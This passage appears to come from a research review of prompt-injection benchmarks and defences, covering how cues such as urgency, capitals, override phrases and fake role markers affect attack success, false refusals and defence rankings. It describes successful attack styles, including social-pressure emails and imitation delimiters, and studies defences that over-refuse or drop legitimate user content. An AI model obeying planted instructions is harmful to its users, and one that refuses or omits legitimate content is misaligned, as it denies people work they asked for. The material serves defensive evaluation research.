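For a mail assistant, the most relevant dataset is a collection of business emails from Enron, all labelled harmless. The classifier correctly classified 99.2% of them when its training data included other Enron emails, but only 82.6% when it included none, which means it wrongly flagged about one in six.

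Fomin identified 14 features that depended on particular datasets, but removing them lowered the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points. He therefore does not claim that they cause the gap. Other features may carry the same information, which would also explain why seven standard methods for reducing such dependence failed to close the gap.

### Ignoring a request or treating it as data

Suppose the operator asks for a Spanish translation of Maria's email, which includes a request for a lunch suggestion. A defence that omits this request makes the translation incomplete, but its attack success rate is still zero.

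Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built the SecFid benchmark to detect such omissions. In one example, the task is to list the universities in a document that contains a planted question about which state Stanford University is in. If the output contains "California", the model executed the question. If Stanford appears in the list, the model processed the question as data, and if the list has only the other universities, the model ignored it. The benchmark has 1,168 examples of extraction, counting, translation and editing. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

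| Defence | Executed | Ignored | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

The rows may not add up to 100%, because a model can both translate a question and answer it, and some outputs fit no category.

Meta-SecAlign and DefensiveTokens have nearly the same attack success rate but handle planted questions differently. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a research note by the same team, looks at the 574 planted questions that the undefended model executed. Meta-SecAlign processed 54% of them as data and ignored 37%, while DefensiveTokens processed 27% as data and ignored 60%.

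Hermon and colleagues conclude that none of the 48 configurations they tested combines high security with high fidelity. This conclusion depends partly on how they define fidelity. They measure it as the share of questions that a model does not ignore, so obeying a planted question counts towards fidelity just as processing it as data does. Undefended Llama-3.3-70B had the highest fidelity, at 96.5%, but processed only 57.1% of the questions as data. Meta-SecAlign raised that share to 70.1%, so it improved both security and fidelity if fidelity counts only the questions processed as data.

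The wording of the planted text affected how models failed. Averaged over all configurations, models executed 12.0% of plain questions and 37.0% of those that followed a fake completed answer. Override phrases made models more likely to ignore the question, which they did in 27.8% of cases. A translator could therefore drop a sentence because it contains a phrase often used in attacks.

Leading models also dropped content when they worked as agents. In 252 scenarios adapted from InjecAgent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool, but their fidelity was 53.2%, 72.6% and 67.1% respectively. Meta-SecAlign lowered Llama-3.3-70B's fidelity from 44.0% to 31.7%. A defended agent may even fail to act. *Heads of Security* (2026) reran the InjecAgent test in the format that SecAlign's developers had used, and 90% to 95% of the defended model's outputs were invalid.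 Its low attack success rate in that test is therefore little evidence that it resists attacks.

Whether a defence should drop a suspicious passage depends on the cost of each mistake. Let α be the probability that the passage is an attack, *C*ₛ the cost of letting an attack through, and *C*𝒻 the cost of dropping harmless text. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of α*C*ₛ, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − α)*C*𝒻. Dropping it is cheaper when

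α > *C*𝒻 / (*C*𝒻 + *C*ₛ).

If a missing sentence does a translation service four times as much harm as a successful attack, the service should drop only passages that are more than 80% likely to be attacks. If a successful attack does a payment agent's user 99 times as much harm as a missing sentence, the threshold is 1%. The best option is to keep the passage as data without obeying it, which this calculation leaves out.

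### Training on harmless look-alikes

If shortcuts arise because a certain feature appears only in attacks, developers can add harmless training examples that contain it. Li and Liu did this for InjecGuard. They gave a trained guard model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged as attacks. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, and retrained the guard model from scratch with these sentences included.

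| Harmless sentences added | NotInject prompts accepted | Other harmless prompts accepted | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 74.6% | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 92.6% | 86.0% | 71.1% |

Training on up to 1,000 of the new sentences reduced false refusals without lowering attack detection below the original guard model's. With 2,000, the retrained model missed more attacks. Retraining from scratch also mattered, because fine-tuning the existing guard model on the new sentences raised acceptance of NotInject prompts to only 68.1%.

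The gains on NotInject are probably somewhat inflated. Li and Liu used the same model and prompt to write both the training sentences and the NotInject test, so InjecGuard may have learned the style of those sentences. On a separate collection of difficult harmless prompts, accuracy rose only from 87.9% to 91.2%, although it had less room to improve.

Changing how a guard model reaches its verdict can have a similar drawback. In *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025), one model argues that a prompt is harmless, another argues that it is an attack, and a third decides. This reduced false refusals on NotInject for two of three models, but the share of attacks caught in a collection of malicious emails fell by an average of 20 percentage points.

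The equivalent remedy for position is to vary where the planted instructions appear during training. This restored Meta-SecAlign's ability to work as an agent and also helped with ordinary questions. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, Llama-3.3-70B scored 50.0% with no defence, 38.9% after training with planted instructions only at the end, and 48.0% after training with them at either end.

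*The Illusion of Role Separation* questions whether adding examples is a lasting solution, because each new set may remove one shortcut and leave another. The paper instead tries to strengthen the real boundary between the system and user messages by leaving a gap of 256 or 512 between their position numbers. On Llama-3-8B, this raised resistance to the extraction attacks from 33% to 62% without any new examples, while training the delimiters' embeddings raised it only to 35%. The gap helped little against attempts to take over the task, raising resistance from 33% to 37%.

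Developers can also train a model to process suspicious text as data. Hermon and colleagues further trained the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model to prefer processing a planted question over ignoring it, and ignoring it over executing it. Although the training included no editing tasks, the share of planted questions that the model ignored on such tasks fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the share it executed fell from 1.1% to 0.7%. They tested only fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapts to the new model might do better.

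## Why benchmark designers leave cues out

A benchmark can reward the same shortcuts as a training set, for instance if only the attacks are in capital letters. Designers therefore try to avoid cues that reveal the right answer, that may have appeared in a defence's training data, or that affect a model's behaviour by themselves. They sometimes remove a cue entirely, but more often they move it around, record where they used it, or let the tester choose the wording.

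### Labels that disclose the answer

The Jev study is the clearest example of designers leaving cues out. When Wu and Lim rebuilt InjecAgent's cases for Jev, the model that picks one action from a list, they recorded which text was trusted but left the words "trusted" and "untrusted" out of the prompt. They say these labels would reveal the benchmark's security annotations. They also read 100 finished cases by hand, partly to check that the wording of the options did not give the labels away.

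Leaving cues out makes sense when testing the model alone, but less so when testing a whole application. The operator of a mail assistant doesn't know which emails contain attacks, but knows they all come from outside and could label every one as untrusted. As long as harmless emails have the label too, it doesn't reveal which ones contain attacks. Jev already had part of this information, because the tool's answer arrived in a field named as the latest tool result. Wu and Lim's results therefore apply to a model that is told where text came from but not how far to trust it.

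Other cues can remain after a designer deletes an obvious label. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, measured the remaining cues in a test that asked models to find the requirements a policy document's author had marked in red or highlighted. They wanted the task to depend on the marking alone, so they rejected any document in which only the marked sentences contained urgent words. They then trained a classifier to find the marked sentences from the text without its colours. It reached an AUC of 0.664, where guessing gives 0.5, and a simple rule that looked for urgent words reached 0.508.

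The wording revealed a little, and urgent words revealed almost nothing. Designers of prompt-injection tests could run the same check by training a simple classifier on letter case, punctuation and length. If the classifier can distinguish attacks from harmless text, a defence can use the same cues.

### Phrases that a defence has already seen

Zverev and colleagues reserve SEP for evaluation. They built another 11,000 examples, mostly from existing datasets, to train and select defences, and used different insistent phrases from those in SEP. They say they made the training data different to test whether a trained defence generalises. However, some of SEP's task types also appear in the training data.

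This precaution makes their training results more convincing. Fine-tuning raised the average separation score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, even though the training data did not contain SEP's insistent phrases. Average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%, so the models also became worse at answering questions they should answer.

For their benchmark BIPIA, Yi and colleagues wrote 30 types of text attack and 20 types of code attack, then randomly assigned half of each to training and half to testing. After fine-tuning on the training half, Vicuna-7B followed 0.5% of the instructions in the test attacks, down from 12.4%. The model can't have memorised the test attacks, but it could have learned a style or position that both halves share, because the same people wrote them and used the same three positions.

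A fixed phrase becomes a bigger problem once a benchmark is public, because developers can filter it out. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could easily do this with the prefix in InjecAgent, and that other wordings might give different results. A defence that deleted this one prefix would turn the benchmark's enhanced condition back into the plain one without making the model any better at ignoring injected instructions.

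Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, object to fixed attacks in general, because it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. In their benchmark, an attack is a small program that receives the attacker's goal and returns the text to plant, so a tester can keep the goal and change the wording. But they also supply a default attack, framed as an important message, and a tester who runs only that attack tests only one wording.

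### Reactions to harm, position and place

Zverev and colleagues use harmless questions in SEP so that they can test whether a model separates instructions from data without also testing for other safety problems, such as whether it carries out openly harmful instructions. They also randomise each question's position to cancel the effect of order.

SEP still has one strong cue, which is that the planted question is unrelated to the text around it. A model could learn to skip anything that changes the subject. That defence might miss Maria's request for a lunch suggestion, because the request follows naturally from her news about the meeting.

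InjecAgent shows how hard it is to make a truly plain condition. When agents get their tools through the prompt, the operator's instructions require them to avoid tool calls that could harm the user, so they have a warning even without the attacker's prefix.

Where the attacker's text appears also matters. Zhan and colleagues put it only in fields that an outsider could edit, such as the body of a review but not its star rating. Attacks succeeded more often in fields that allow varied content, such as the text of a tweet, than in restricted ones, such as the name of a calendar event. The researchers suggest that an instruction blends in better where almost anything could appear.

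### The choices side by side

Two recent benchmarks label the parts of an attack in more detail. *INFUSE*, from October 2026, records the channel through which each instruction reached the agent, such as a file or a program's output. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) used interchangeable parts to build attacks on copies of six popular websites. These attacks succeed if the agent clicks a planted button or link.

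The table separates the reasons that designers give from inferences about their choices.

| Benchmark | Delimiters and position | Emphasis and override phrases | Reason given | Inferred reason or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, by Zverev and colleagues | Task and data in separate messages; question at the start or end at random | Plain or insistent, with a label | Isolate separation from harm; cancel order effects | An unrelated question still stands out |
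| Jev study, by Wu and Lim | Named fields without trust labels | Varied separately | Trust labels would reveal the annotations | Field names still show the source |
| BIPIA, by Yi and colleagues | Start, middle or end; each model's documented chat template | No stated rule | Study position; treat models consistently and fairly | Splitting attack types prevents memorising |
| InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues | A field that an outsider could edit | Every case with and without one prefix | See how a common attack phrase changes results | The plain version is a baseline |
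| AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues | Realistic, varied places in tool results | Tester chooses; the default claims priority | Fixed attacks ignore the model and its defence | One goal can have many wordings |
| *INFUSE* | Before, after, within or instead of existing text | Templates, plain or obfuscated | Blend in with real content; trace failures to a channel | Labels could separate position from channel |
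| TRAP, by Korgul and colleagues | Button or link in text that users can edit | Override phrases are one of five labelled methods | Show when and why attacks succeed | No plain version, so no baseline |

None of the reasons in the table is specifically about capital letters. BIPIA varies position carefully but has no stated policy on letter case or override phrases. A benchmark may therefore lack capitals simply because of how its designers write, and it would be wrong to cite their absence as evidence that the designers considered capitals and rejected them.

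Designers more often aim for realistic placement. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo puts its attacks inside believable content instead of appending them to a tool's output. WASP, a benchmark for web agents, runs whole tasks in a browser, but according to *INFUSE* its attacks appear only in web pages. Someone choosing a coding agent would also need to know how it treats files, settings and error messages.

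### Attackers who choose their own words

Attackers don't have to follow a benchmark's formatting rules. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to make a simulated email assistant send a message the user had not requested. Participants submitted 208,095 different prompts. They knew which defences they faced, received feedback and could try again without penalty.

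One successful email reads like a note from a friend. The writer asks whether the reader has sent a confirmation, says it is needed at once because the boss is angry, and promises pizza and beer as thanks. The email uses urgency and social pressure but has no override phrase and hardly any capitals. A benchmark that removed every claim of urgency or relied on override phrases would miss it.

Imitation delimiters were also common. The best teams often inserted role markers to make the email look like a new message from the user, so the organisers removed such tokens from the input in the contest's second phase. Of the contest's two models, Phi-3 was vulnerable to direct commands, while GPT-4o mini required attacks that seemed to fit the user's task.

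These examples show that emphasis and delimiters belong in a realistic test, but not how often attackers use them. Abdelnabi and colleagues label about 130,000 prompts as direct instruction, obfuscation or social engineering. These categories don't separate urgent emails from calm ones or capitals from lower case. The emails are public, so someone could count how many use each cue, but the count would describe contestants pursuing one fixed goal for prizes, and criminals may write differently.

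The contest results also suggest that success against fixed phrases can make a defence look stronger than it is. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign, the defence trained to ignore instructions in data, succeeded less than 5% of the time on earlier benchmarks but 32% of the time on these emails. The emails succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5 mini. Wording is only one possible cause of the gap. The contestants also adapted their attacks over many attempts, and two of the collection's released subsets contain only prompts that had already triggered the tool.

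Detectors had a similar problem. In AgentDojo, adding a separate attack detector cut attack success to 8%, a result Abdelnabi and colleagues link to the benchmark's simple templates. In their contest, text classifiers caught only 60% to 68% of attacks, partly because the attacks could look like ordinary business email. A language model used as a judge caught 99.4%.

The emails remain useful against newer models. Abdelnabi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort successful attacks into 12 families, including false authority, social pressure and attacks on boundaries. They then generated 500 new prompts from these families, of which 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

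### Emphasis in ordinary documents

Removing emphasis from a test also hides a defence's false alarms. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported that they had scanned 6,462 policy documents in Word format and found deliberate red text or highlighting in 32.8%, and in 10.3% it marked a sentence that states an obligation. The policy writers were emphasising instructions to their own readers, which a defence against embedded instructions might mistake for an attack.

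The scan covers colour but not capital letters, so it doesn't show that a third of documents would trigger a guard model. The colour usually never reaches the model, because widely used converters discard it when they turn a Word file into text. A converter that keeps the colour has to write it as a tag, which puts a marker around an obligation in the model's input.

Those markers can be essential to the task. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 documents and asked which requirements the author had singled out. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of marked requirements that the model found with the share of its answers that were right. The model scored 0.075 with plain text and 0.690 with the researchers' version, which kept the colours and added notes on their meaning. The task depends on colour by design, so a large gap is expected. But a defence that strips emphasis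 from every document would cause the same loss.

A test therefore needs both attacks and harmless text that contain cues, because a poor detector can look excellent on one of them alone. Wu and Maslowski used 5,000 emails from LLMail-Inject as the attacks and NotInject, the set of harmless prompts with trigger words, to measure false alarms. As a simple detector, Gemma-3-12B caught 95.7% of the attacks but accepted only 58.5% of the harmless prompts. Phi-4-mini caught only 17.4% of the attacks but accepted 99.1% of the harmless prompts.

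The harmless text used to test a detector also has to resemble what the application will receive. In the LLMail-Inject contest, the organisers set the detectors' thresholds to keep false alarms below 5% on 300 synthetic emails and the test set of TaskTracker, one of the detectors. The false-alarm rate could exceed 5% at a company whose managers write in capitals.

### Removing, randomising or labelling

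A tester with several hundred emails like Maria's could remove, randomise or label urgent wording. Removing it makes the test small and easy to interpret, but the result applies only to plain requests. Randomising gives each email urgent or plain wording by chance. With labelling, the tester also records which wording each email has and reports a separate result for each version.

GPT-4's results on SEP show how much this choice can matter. Its separation score would have been 37.3% if the test had left the cue out. If the cue had been randomised but not labelled, readers would have seen only the overall score of 20.8%, and not the 8.3% on insistent questions.

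Randomising a cue such as urgency works as a control only if the cue is equally common in attacks and in harmless text. Urgency then doesn't help distinguish attacks from harmless emails, so a defence can't gain by reacting to it. This is the right test for the mail assistant itself, because urgency never gives an email's sender the authority to command the assistant.

It is a less obvious choice for a guard model, whose job is to estimate how likely an attack is. If real attacks are urgent more often than ordinary emails, urgency is legitimate evidence. By Bayes' rule,

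odds of an attack after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue | attack) / P(cue | harmless).

Suppose that 60% of attacks and 15% of harmless emails are urgent, and that one email in 1,000 is an attack. Urgency is four times as common in attacks, so it raises the odds that an email is an attack from 1:999 to 4:999, a probability of about 0.4%. The cue is informative, but rejecting every urgent email would be a mistake for nearly any application. A randomised test can't show whether a guard model gives urgency the right weight for real email, because randomising makes urgency uninformative and the right weight in the test is therefore zero. To check the weight, the tester would also need a sample with realistic proportions of attacks and urgent emails.

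TRAP is the fullest example of labelling. Korgul and colleagues combined seven principles of persuasion with five methods of manipulating models and tried all 35 combinations on 18 tasks with six models. They kept the attacks to similar lengths so that length was less likely to explain the differences. They report each method's share of the 948 successes, which can be converted into a success rate because each method had 756 runs. Override phrases succeeded in 14.6% of runs and fixed adversarial suffixes in 30.7%. Appeals to authority and appeals to scarcity each succeeded in 24.1%, close to the overall average of 25.1%.

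Every attack in TRAP uses some principle and some method, so these rates show which parts work better than others but not whether any of them works better than a plain request. Korgul and colleagues also note that real attacks mix such elements naturally and may work differently from assembled ones. Their results support this concern. When they changed at most a fifth of the attack's text on two tasks to mention what the user had asked for, successes rose from 7 to 39 and from 14 to 35 out of 210 runs. Realism depends partly on how well an attack fits its surroundings, which is hard to capture in a label.

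Labels also don't help if two cues change together. In TRAP's main test, buttons accounted for 77.5% of successes and links for the rest, but each task used only one or the other, so the difference could have come from the tasks. Korgul and colleagues therefore ran 35 matched pairs on a single email task. Buttons still succeeded far more often, for example 46% to 6% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The Jev study is a good model for how to include the missing baseline. In one experiment, Wu and Lim introduced the attacker's request as "additional", "related" or "directly related" material. Compared with the neutral "additional", "directly related" raised the probability of the attacker's action by 0.003. They had decided beforehand that any change below 0.02 would be too small to matter, so they could report the effect as real but negligible.

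Labelling cues takes fewer trials than the usual objection to it assumes. Five cues that are each present or absent make 32 versions of every email, and detecting a ten-point difference between versions takes about 390 trials of each, or 12,480 in total. But the tester doesn't need to compare the versions one by one. Each cue is present in half of all trials and absent in the other half, so about 780 trials, or 25 per version, are enough to estimate every cue's average effect. Finding out whether one cue changes another's effect by ten points takes about four times as many, or 3,120, which is still manageable for an automated test.

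Labelling the cues is therefore the best default for a benchmark that compares defences, provided that it includes a plain version, neutral filler and harmless emails with the same cues. Removing the cues still suits a narrow question, such as whether a model can tell instructions from data at all. Neither choice stops developers from training on the wordings once they are public. In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, the organisers blocked attacks from the first phase and close paraphrases of them, so contestants had to find new ones. Each release of a benchmark could similarly replace the urgent phrases but keep the categories, so that results from different years remain comparable.

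## How cues change the ranking of defences

Cues affect some models and defences far more than others, so the wording of a test can change which one ranks first and which one an operator might choose. The cleanest evidence comes from Zverev and colleagues, who tested nine models with no added defence on SEP's planted questions, in both neutral and insistent wording.

### Two models that change places

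Llama-2 is better than GPT-3.5 at ignoring neutral planted questions, with a separation score of 61.0% against 55.2%. On insistent questions, Llama-2 scores only 29.5%, while GPT-3.5 scores 57.8%. The overall ranking therefore depends on the proportion of neutral and insistent questions in the test.

Let *w* be the share of neutral questions among those that count towards a model's score, which are the ones it can answer when asked directly. If *w* is the same for both models, Llama-2 leads when

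61.0*w* + 29.5(1 − *w*) > 55.2*w* + 57.8(1 − *w*).

This simplifies to 34.1*w* > 28.3, so Llama-2 leads only if neutral questions make up more than about 83% of the questions scored. In SEP they made up 46% or 47%, and GPT-3.5 led 56.6% to 44.3%.

The published standard errors put the threshold between about 78% and 88%. The true uncertainty is larger, because SEP's 9,160 cases reuse only 50 neutral questions and 50 insistent ones. Another set of 50 neutral questions might erase Llama-2's lead of 5.8 points, but GPT-3.5's lead of 28.3 points on insistent questions is much less likely to disappear.

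An overall score can also make two models look equal when they aren't. Gemma-7B scored 56.9%, almost the same as GPT-3.5, but it was 8.2 points ahead on neutral questions and 6.2 points behind on insistent ones. The near-tie therefore depends on SEP's mix of the two types, and Gemma-7B would lead on any mix with more than 43% neutral questions.

Most of the ranking stays the same when the wording changes. Gemma-2B comes first and Phi-3-mini last with either kind of question. Five of the 36 pairs of models change order, and only the two that include GPT-3.5 do so by clearly more than the published errors.

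The type of task can reverse rankings, as cues can. Llama-3 separates instructions from data better than Zephyr on information-processing tasks such as summarising (42.4% against 31.5%) but worse on creative ones (18.5% against 27.2%). This complicates comparisons between benchmarks, which usually differ in their tasks as well as their wording.

### Two defensive prompts on five benchmarks

Chen and colleagues compared two prompt-based defences in their work on DefensiveTokens. The reminder prompt adds a sentence after the user's instruction, telling the model not to follow any instructions in the data. The sandwich prompt repeats the task after the data. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, where lower is better.

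| Benchmark | No defence | Reminder | Sandwich | DefensiveTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 51.4% | 34.6% | 56.7% | 0.5% |
| SEP | 79.1% | 75.2% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
| InjecAgent | 29.6% | 42.2% | 14.8% | 2.7% |
| TaskTracker | 16.4% | 19.8% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| CyberSecEval2 | 49.1% | 43.6% | 41.8% | 3.6% |

The reminder looks like the better defence on AlpacaFarm, where the sandwich prompt appears useless, but on InjecAgent the sandwich prompt looks better and the reminder appears to do harm. The two prompts differ by only one of CyberSecEval2's 55 test cases.

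The reversal doesn't show that wording caused it, because these benchmarks differ in several other ways:

- AlpacaFarm's attacks tell the model to print a fixed word. They use an override phrase, a fake completed answer or both, and the published figure is the highest of the three success rates. An attack succeeds only if the reply begins with that word.
- The SEP attacks ask a harmless question, and a judge model counts an answer anywhere in the reply.
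- InjecAgent's attacks, here in their plain wording, ask an agent to make a harmful tool call.

Chen and colleagues report only the strongest AlpacaFarm attack, so the figures for the reminder and the sandwich prompt may come from different attack texts.

The order also depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the reminder beats the sandwich prompt on SEP as well as AlpacaFarm, while with Falcon3-7B the sandwich prompt does better on all five benchmarks. But the sandwich prompt beats the reminder on TaskTracker and InjecAgent with all four models tested, and DefensiveTokens beat both prompts in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

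### PromptSleuth's three tiers

*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) introduces a benchmark with three tiers of increasing difficulty. The Easy tier uses established attacks, such as override phrases, on prompts with a single task. The Medium tier adds techniques such as emotional appeals, threats and instructions wrapped in JSON. The Hard tier combines old and new techniques in prompts with several tasks.

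The ranking of DataSentinel and PromptArmor depends on the tier. DataSentinel, a detector fine-tuned to recognise injections, makes no mistakes on the Easy tier, while PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find them, misses 3.7% of attacks. On the Medium tier, DataSentinel misses 55% of attacks and PromptArmor misses 12%. On the Hard tier, DataSentinel misses fewer attacks than PromptArmor (28% against 35%), but it flags every harmless prompt, while PromptArmor flags 12%.

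The results for prompt-based defences are much harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues score every defence by how many harmless prompts it wrongly flags and how many attacks it fails to flag. But a sandwich prompt only changes what the model writes and doesn't flag anything. When they describe their metrics, they don't explain how to turn that output into a flag. They later describe attack success rate and utility as better suited to defences of this kind.

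The figures also look implausible. On the Medium tier, the four prompt-based defences supposedly flag 100% of harmless prompts and miss 88% to 99% of attacks. Reversing every verdict would catch 88% to 99% of attacks with no false positives, which points to a problem with the scoring or the labels. The same defences have a 0% false positive rate on the Easy tier, although the two tiers differ mainly in their attacks.

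DataSentinel's results have a different inconsistency. It misses 66.7% of attacks overall, more than on any single tier, which is impossible if the overall figure is an average of the three. The two analyses must have used different samples or settings. The tier results are therefore reasonable evidence that new attacks can change a ranking, but poor evidence of where sandwich prompts or delimiters rank.

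The benchmark may also suit PromptSleuth, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose. A language model summarises the tasks in the system prompt and in the user's input, then flags any task in the input that is unrelated to the system prompt. With GPT-5-mini, this defence misses 0.07% of the attacks in their own benchmark and 3.4% of those in AgentDojo, where an attack may differ from the user's task only in asking for the most expensive hotel instead of the cheapest.

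With the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, PromptSleuth wrongly flags 14.5% of harmless prompts in its own benchmark, partly because it mistakes task-like passages in the data for injections. Maria's request for a lunch suggestion is a passage of this kind.

### How a test can favour one defence

A defence has an advantage if the test attacks resemble those in its training data. DataSentinel missed no attacks on its developers' benchmark but missed 49% on AgentDojo. DefensiveTokens may have had this advantage on AlpacaFarm, because both their training data and the test attacks included fake completed answers. However, they also did well on TaskTracker, whose attacks are worded differently, so the resemblance can't explain all of their success.

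Unequal tuning can have just as large an effect. Changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, lowered the attack success rate of DefensiveTokens on Llama-3.1-8B from 23.6% to 0.5%. On Falcon3-7B, using five tokens instead of one lowered it from 70.2% to 4.8%. Chen and colleagues ran these trials on AlpacaFarm, which they also used in their main results. The reminder and the sandwich prompt each had one fixed wording.

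To give prompting a fairer chance, they used an optimisation program, TextGrad, to search for a better defensive prompt over 150 steps. On Llama-3-8B, the resulting prompt stopped every ordinary AlpacaFarm attack, but the model's win rate on SEP's normal tasks fell from 50.0% to 1.1%. On Falcon3-7B, TextGrad's prompt raised attack success from 84.6% to 97.1%. Putting similar effort into tuning each defence therefore doesn't guarantee equally good versions of them. Ranking by attack success alone would also have placed the Llama-3-8B prompt highly, even though it made the model almost useless for normal tasks.

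Automated tuning can also overfit a defence to the tests used to evaluate it. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Shaheer, Islam and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested detection prompts against a pool of attacks and had a larger model revise them. They acknowledge that their benchmark may match their defences' strengths too closely.

Chat templates can also distort a comparison. In SEP, the Gemma models and Starling had plain-text labels instead of real system and user roles. The two Gemma models have the highest basic separation scores and Starling has the second lowest, so the labels don't shift every model's score in the same direction. But it's unclear how much of Gemma's lead comes from the labels rather than the model.

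Trained defences are especially sensitive to this problem because they learn to rely on a particular template. Chen and colleagues reduced it by retraining StruQ and SecAlign on the same four models they used for DefensiveTokens. Wang and colleagues ran the released versions of rival defences with their recommended settings. This respects each developer's choices, but the defences run on different models, so the ranking reflects differences between models as well as between defences.

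Testing with fixed attack phrases can hide large differences between defences. On Llama-3-8B, ordinary AlpacaFarm attacks succeeded in one of 208 cases (0.5%) against DefensiveTokens and in none against a version of StruQ that trains a small set of added weights. When GCG optimised the attack text against each defence, the rates rose to 37.5% and 4.8%. Switching to GCG also cut the reminder's advantage over the sandwich prompt from 22 points to about three, with attacks succeeding at least 96% of the time against both. The user's tasks and the attacker's goal stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the attack text much better than a comparison between benchmarks.

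*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most tests of defences use a fixed list of attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* recommends starting with a standard attack, then rewording it to look less like an instruction, and finally adapting it to the defence. Rashidi reviewed six papers on defences, including StruQ, and found that none varied the attack's framing as a separate factor. Those papers therefore can't show whether their rankings would hold under other framings.

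### Better discrimination or greater readiness to refuse

Two guard models may be equally good at telling attacks from harmless emails but rank differently because one refuses more readily. Suppose one blocks 95% of attacks and 20% of harmless emails, while the other blocks 80% and 5%. The first looks better on a test that contains only attacks, and the second on a test of false refusals.

Signal detection theory separates these two qualities. Let *H* be the share of attacks that a defence blocks and *F* the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.95) is 1.645. Discrimination, *d*′, and the criterion, *c*, are then

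*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d*′ means a guard model discriminates better, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily. Both guard models have a *d*′ of about 2.49 (1.645 + 0.842 for the first and 0.842 + 1.645 for the second). The first has a *c* of −0.40 and the second has a *c* of +0.40.

The choice between the two guard models depends on how common attacks are and how much harm a missed attack or a blocked harmless email does. If 100 of 10,000 emails are attacks, the first model stops 15 more attacks than the second but blocks 1,485 more harmless emails, or 99 for each extra attack stopped.

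A cue can move a single defence between these two positions. Suppose capital letters raise the share of attacks that a guard model blocks from 80% to 95%, and the share of harmless emails it blocks from 5% to 20%. A benchmark with capitals only in its attacks would measure only the first change, so the guard model would seem to have become more accurate.

The detection prompts that Shaheer and colleagues tested illustrate the difference. On Llama-3.2-3B, their most detailed prompt missed 3% of attacks but wrongly flagged 49% of harmless inputs. On Llama-3-8B, it missed 19% and wrongly flagged 11%. *d*′ is about 1.9 for the first model and 2.1 for the second, so they differ mostly in how readily they flag inputs. The preprint doesn't discuss these figures in its text, so they are more useful as an illustration than as evidence about the prompts.

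On Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, PromptSleuth with GPT-4.1-mini separates attacks from harmless prompts better than PromptArmor does, with a *d*′ of about 4.2 against 2.7. PromptSleuth catches 99.9% of attacks but wrongly flags 14.5% of harmless prompts, while PromptArmor catches 91.8% and wrongly flags 9.3%.

A prompt-based or trained defence might not block anything, but a similar calculation is possible with SEP's two runs. Leaving a question unanswered is correct if the question is in the data and a false alarm if it is in the instructions. The table shows the results for four cases from Zverev and colleagues. The *d*′ values are upper limits because they assume that a model never answers a question in the data after failing to answer it in its instructions.

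| Model and change | Separation score | Utility | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best template | 20.8% → 95.3% | 83.3% → 96.6% | 0.6 → 3.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, fine-tuning | 13.3% → 97.0% | 84.8% → 69.2% | 0.4 → 2.5 |
| Llama-2 (7B), fine-tuning | 44.3% → 93.3% | 83.3% → 16.5% | 1.1 → 1.3 |
| Gemma-2B, best template | 73.2% → 92.4% | 36.7% → 15.3% | 1.0 → 1.2 |

All four models ended with separation scores above 92%, but only GPT-4 and Phi-3-mini became much better at distinguishing instructions from data. Llama-2 and Gemma-2B mostly stopped answering questions wherever they appeared.

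These calculations assume that attacks and harmless inputs produce bell-shaped distributions of equal width inside the defence. If that is wrong, *d*′ can change even when only the defence's readiness to refuse has changed. For guard models that output scores, a tester can avoid the assumption by setting each model's threshold to give the same false refusal rate, then comparing how many attacks each one catches.

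### System prompts mostly change the criterion

Instructions from the operator can cause the same kind of shift. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under 72 system prompts. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harm or treating quoted text as data. Each priority had a vague version, an explicit version and an explicit version with a rule for doubtful cases, and each version had three wordings.

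The priority affected readiness to refuse (the criterion) much more than discrimination (*d*′). It explained 28.6% of the variation in the criterion and 8.0% in *d*′, after setting aside what the other factors explained. All 13 models refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing than when told to prioritise answering.

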